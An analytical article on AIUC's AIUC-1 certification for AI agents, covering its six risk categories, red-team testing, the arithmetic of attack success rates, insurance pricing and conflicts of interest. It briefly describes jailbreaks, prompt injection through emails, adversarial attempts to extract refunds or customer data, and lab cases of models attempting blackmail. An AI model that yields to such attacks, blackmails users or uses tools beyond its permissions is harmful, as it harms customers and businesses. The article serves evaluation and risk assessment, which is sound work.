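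Kvist said AIUC met more than 500 people, including security leaders and lawyers, at companies that use AI and asked what worried them about agents. AIUC used their answers in a standard with six categories. The examples in the table come from Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide by the first audit firm that AIUC accredited.

| Category | Examples of what the assessment covers |
|---|---|
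| Data and privacy | Customer-data policies, access controls, protection against leaks |
| Security | Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, monitoring |
| Safety | Outside testing, human review of harmful outputs |
| Reliability | Invented answers, unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval procedures, plans for failures, checks on suppliers |
| Society | Barriers to cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security |

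A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. A prompt injection can do the same through instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email.

Stan (2026), in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*, counts 51 requirements. The number can change because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026).

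In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The response uses the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund to show how a control works. The agent's maker must show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions are limited, and that the system records each use of a tool. The maker can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent break the rules.

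Many requirements call for disclosure and do not set a pass mark. Kvist said this made agreement easier, because a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks. It also means that two certified agents may differ considerably in safety, so a buyer has to read the report as well as look for the certificate. According to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani and a guest from Schellman, the report runs to about 100 pages and replaces about 70 per cent of the usual exchange of security questionnaires between buyer and seller.

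Kvist calls AIUC-1 a "SOC 2 for AI agents". He told VentureBeat that SOC 2 does not deal with invented answers or an agent's use of tools. The comparison is fair about what the two cover but less apt about who oversees them, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The American accountants' professional body governs SOC 2, whereas AIUC wrote AIUC-1 and accredits the auditors itself.

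### From gap analysis to certificate

Before a customer signs a contract, AIUC does a gap analysis. It compares the public evidence about the product with the standard, then goes through the requirements row by row with the customer. Kvist said this can take as little as 24 hours and produces an estimate of the work and the price. Labenz suggested that prices range from five to six figures, which Kvist called "broadly correct". Larger companies usually pay more because their products can fail in more ways and the certificate is worth more to them.

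The work required varies even more than the price. AIUC's largest customer at the time had thousands of employees, and its security team needed only a few hours to collect evidence. The smallest had two or three employees when it started, and AIUC had to help it build many of the safeguards. Schellman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks, while Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a customer-service agent, allows up to ten.

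The customer then has to prove that its safeguards exist. These might include a groundedness filter, which checks whether the company's own documents support an answer, and a written plan for what staff do after a serious failure. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, reports that auditors examine the code, configuration and logs of the product in use.

AIUC also attacks the agent to check that safeguards such as filters work. It bases these tests on a database of real incidents, such as the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, and on more speculative laboratory results, such as models that tried to blackmail a user. When testing a customer-service agent, Kvist's team tries thousands of times to make it produce racist remarks, grant undeserved refunds or reveal another customer's data. AIUC helps its client fix any weaknesses it finds, then tests the agent again.

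The certificate lasts one year, and the customer must undergo new technical tests every quarter to keep it. AI products often change faster than that. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a new model, prompt, tool or permission could be a reason to reassess a system. A buyer therefore needs to know which version AIUC tested. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results too, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

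Kvist said in 2025 that AIUC was also experimenting with certificates for specific deployments, such as a voice agent working with one bank's own customers and policies. In its 2026 response, AIUC urged regulators to make clear that a supplier's general certificate does not show that a bank has set up the product safely. This is good advice, and following it would also increase demand for AIUC's deployment certificates.

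### What a 90 per cent improvement means

According to AIUC's own figures, which Kvist gave to The Cognitive Revolution, some kinds of attack succeed up to 25 per cent of the time in the first round, and fixes often reduce the failure rate by 90 per cent. A reduction of that size would lower a 25 per cent failure rate to 2.5 per cent.

Even 25 failures in 1,000 can be a lot if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Before the fixes, ten attempts would have given about the same chance. The improvement helps if the system notices and blocks people who keep trying, but much less if one success is enough to expose a whole customer database.

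The attacks may also change between rounds, and Kvist did not tell Labenz how much of each round is new. Labenz brought up *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others on what happens when attackers adapt to a defence. A developer can usually stop a fixed list of attacks, but the human testers in the study got past every defence. If AIUC repeats attacks that the customer has just defended against, a 90 per cent fall partly measures how well the customer prepared for a known test. New attacks in the later rounds would make the result more convincing.

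Kvist accepted the general point, saying that there are "no panaceas" and that anyone can breach any system with enough effort, as in ordinary cybersecurity. In response, AIUC adds newly discovered attacks to its quarterly tests, and stops testing when customers no longer think more confidence is worth the cost. That is a sensible way to run a testing business, but it makes the level of safety depend on what buyers will pay for.

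### Pricing without a loss history

A customer can then buy insurance, with terms based partly on the test results. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy* (2025), the insurance covers both the agent's maker and the maker's customers. VentureBeat reports that the covered failures include data breaches, discriminatory hiring, intellectual property infringement and wrong automated decisions.

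Dattani said insurers have so few past claims to price from because AI changes too quickly and because they don't see many of the losses. Citing a study by the accounting firm EY, he said large companies were losing about a million dollars because of AI, while smaller ones lost thousands or tens of thousands and often wrote the money off.

AIUC's tests are meant to show how often an agent fails and in what way. Insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can price each type of failure. Dattani said insurers could put the test results straight into their pricing models.

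A laboratory test does not show how often real people will attack the agent, which the insurer also needs to know to estimate losses. If an agent handles a million conversations a year and one in 10,000 includes a serious attempt to get an undeserved refund, it faces 100 attempts a year. If a successful attempt costs $2,000 on average, the expected yearly loss is $50,000 at a failure rate of 25 per cent and $5,000 at 2.5 per cent. But if attempts are ten times as common as the insurer assumed, the expected loss after the fixes is $50,000, as much as the insurer had expected before them.

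The tests are probably more useful for comparing agents. If two companies sell similar products to similar customers, the one whose agent fails less often in testing should pay a lower premium, even if nobody knows the exact number of attacks. Insurers can reward better safeguards this way, but the comparison doesn't give them enough information to get the overall price right.

Insurers also need to know whether many policyholders could suffer losses at once. Two agents that each do well in testing may rely on the same model, and a newly discovered weakness in it could affect both on the same day. Testing each agent separately will not show how large the combined loss might be. AIUC has advised the Financial Stability Board to monitor how many institutions depend on the same models and platforms.

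Dattani also described parametric insurance, which pays an agreed sum when a measurable event occurs. A policy might pay $1 million as soon as an agent's behavior meets a written definition of failure, rather than after a court settles the damages. This suits a business that needs money quickly, but the payment may be more or less than the business lost. The definition must be precise enough for the insurer and customer to agree on whether the failure happened.

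### Who pays the examiner

The company that wants a good result pays for the test, much as bond issuers paid Moody's and other agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave low ratings could lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Labenz asked the founders how AIUC would avoid the same competitive pressure to lower its standards.

Zeltser, who has no evident stake in AIUC, considers the company's incentives the most important question about the certificate. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff also help customers fix gaps before testing the result.

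Outside auditors provide some separation. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that accredited firms assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman says it does not act as a consultant. The British standards body BSI also offers the audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. However, the customer chooses the auditor, and Zeltser notes that competition for repeat business has already damaged the credibility of SOC 2. The customer also has a lot of influence over which agent and tools the audit includes.

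Kvist replied to Labenz that Moody's had only its reputation at stake, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Dattani explained that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies for insurers. The insurers would pay the claims, and AIUC's pay would depend on their profit. If losses were high, AIUC would earn much less or nothing from the policies. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with it and it would go out of business.

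The founders have not published the terms, but a hypothetical example shows how they could affect AIUC's incentives. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 for certification and buys $5 million of cover at a rate of 1 per cent, a premium of $50,000. If AIUC keeps 20 per cent of the premium, it earns $10,000 from the policy. A bad year could wipe out that $10,000, but AIUC would still have the $100,000 certification fee. It would have reason to fear losing its insurers, but in the short run it would earn more by keeping a doubtful customer than by turning it away.

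Dattani expects almost every valuable AI product to need outside testing, but thinks low-risk products, such as tools for writing advertisements, may not need insurance. With customers who don't buy a policy, AIUC is in a position close to that of Moody's, because it loses no insurance income when their products fail and only its reputation gives it a reason to be strict.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) argues against letting developers choose who certifies them. Weil is writing about proposed laws under which the government would license private verifiers, and the most advanced AI developers would usually select and pay them. The paper does not discuss AIUC. California's SB 813, the bill that Dattani criticised, has failed, but the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, also relies on licensed verifiers. Weil expects developers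 to look for the most lenient verifier. To catch every lenient verifier, a government would need much of the expertise it was trying to obtain from them.

Like Kvist, Weil puts more trust in insurers, and would require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurers could then hire independent specialists to do the testing. AIUC works partly this way, because insurers commit money based on its tests, but its certification customers pay it directly. If the insurers paid for the tests and chose the tester, the founders' answer to the Moody's question would be much stronger.

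The conflict is milder where the buyer would suffer the harm. Weil points out that manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests, and that this still works because their customers want products that will not hurt them. A bank buying a customer-service agent likewise has good reason to reject a worthless certificate. Buyers put the least commercial pressure on AIUC in the "society" category, which covers the harms to outsiders that Kvist admitted buyers may overlook. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements in that category and in "safety".

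Other ties complicate AIUC's independence. Dattani said the companies AIUC certifies suggest safeguards for the standard, which adds practical knowledge but also gives them influence over the rules they are tested against. He also said that Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer is "deeply involved" in shaping AIUC-1. Kvist used to work at Anthropic and an Anthropic co-founder has invested in AIUC, so AIUC has closer ties to Anthropic than to JPMorgan Chase or the software company Confluent, whose security staff also contribute.

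This could matter because AIUC may one day have to judge Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which Kvist considers closer to an agent than to a bare model. AIUC already works with Cognition, which sells its own coding agents. AIUC would be easier to trust if it published rules on who must stay out of decisions about Anthropic and its competitors, though none of this is evidence of favouritism.

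AIUC has acknowledged part of the problem by disclosing its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warning that reliance on a few testers or methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If many banks accepted the same certificate, they could all miss the same weakness. The warning is awkward for AIUC because its own plans, as Sourcery summarised them, included a single dominant standard.

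### Certificates and policies so far

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with a live insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, according to AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*. AgentInsured is an anonymous website, so this is weak evidence that ElevenLabs was the first. The date is plausible, though, because AIUC had added its controls for voice agents the month before.

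In August 2026 Lovable, whose product builds software from plain-language descriptions, became the first coding-agent platform with the certificate. Stan reports that customers who use a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market of many insurers, and that certification and cover "arrive together". The founders had described insurance as an addition some customers would not need, so AIUC may have changed its offer or arranged a special package for Lovable. Stan also says the certifier underwrites the risk, but under the arrangement Dattani described, the insurers pay the claims.

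Stan reports that 80 per cent of the people who build with Lovable have no technical background, so many of them cannot check the software it writes. A certificate for Lovable's agent does not certify every application made with it. How much the insurance helps these users depends on the policy's limit and exclusions.

AIUC had reportedly raised $40 million by September 2026, a sign of investors' confidence. A paid claim would be better evidence that the insurance works, but insurers and their customers usually keep claims private, so the first one might not be announced publicly.

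AIUC has competitors. S&P Global reported in February 2026 on Testudo, a startup whose chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, wanted to begin underwriting AI risks early. Weil notes that the established insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for chatbot errors. AIUC's main advantage over them is its standard, if enough buyers start asking for it.

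Three other insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for claims involving AI, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. This supports Kvist's prediction that AI insurance will separate from ordinary policies, as cyber insurance did, and it could send customers to AIUC. But S&P Global's example of an expensive AI claim is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. Testing a model with thousands of prompts might show that it repeats passages from a book, but not whether its developer obtained the book legally.
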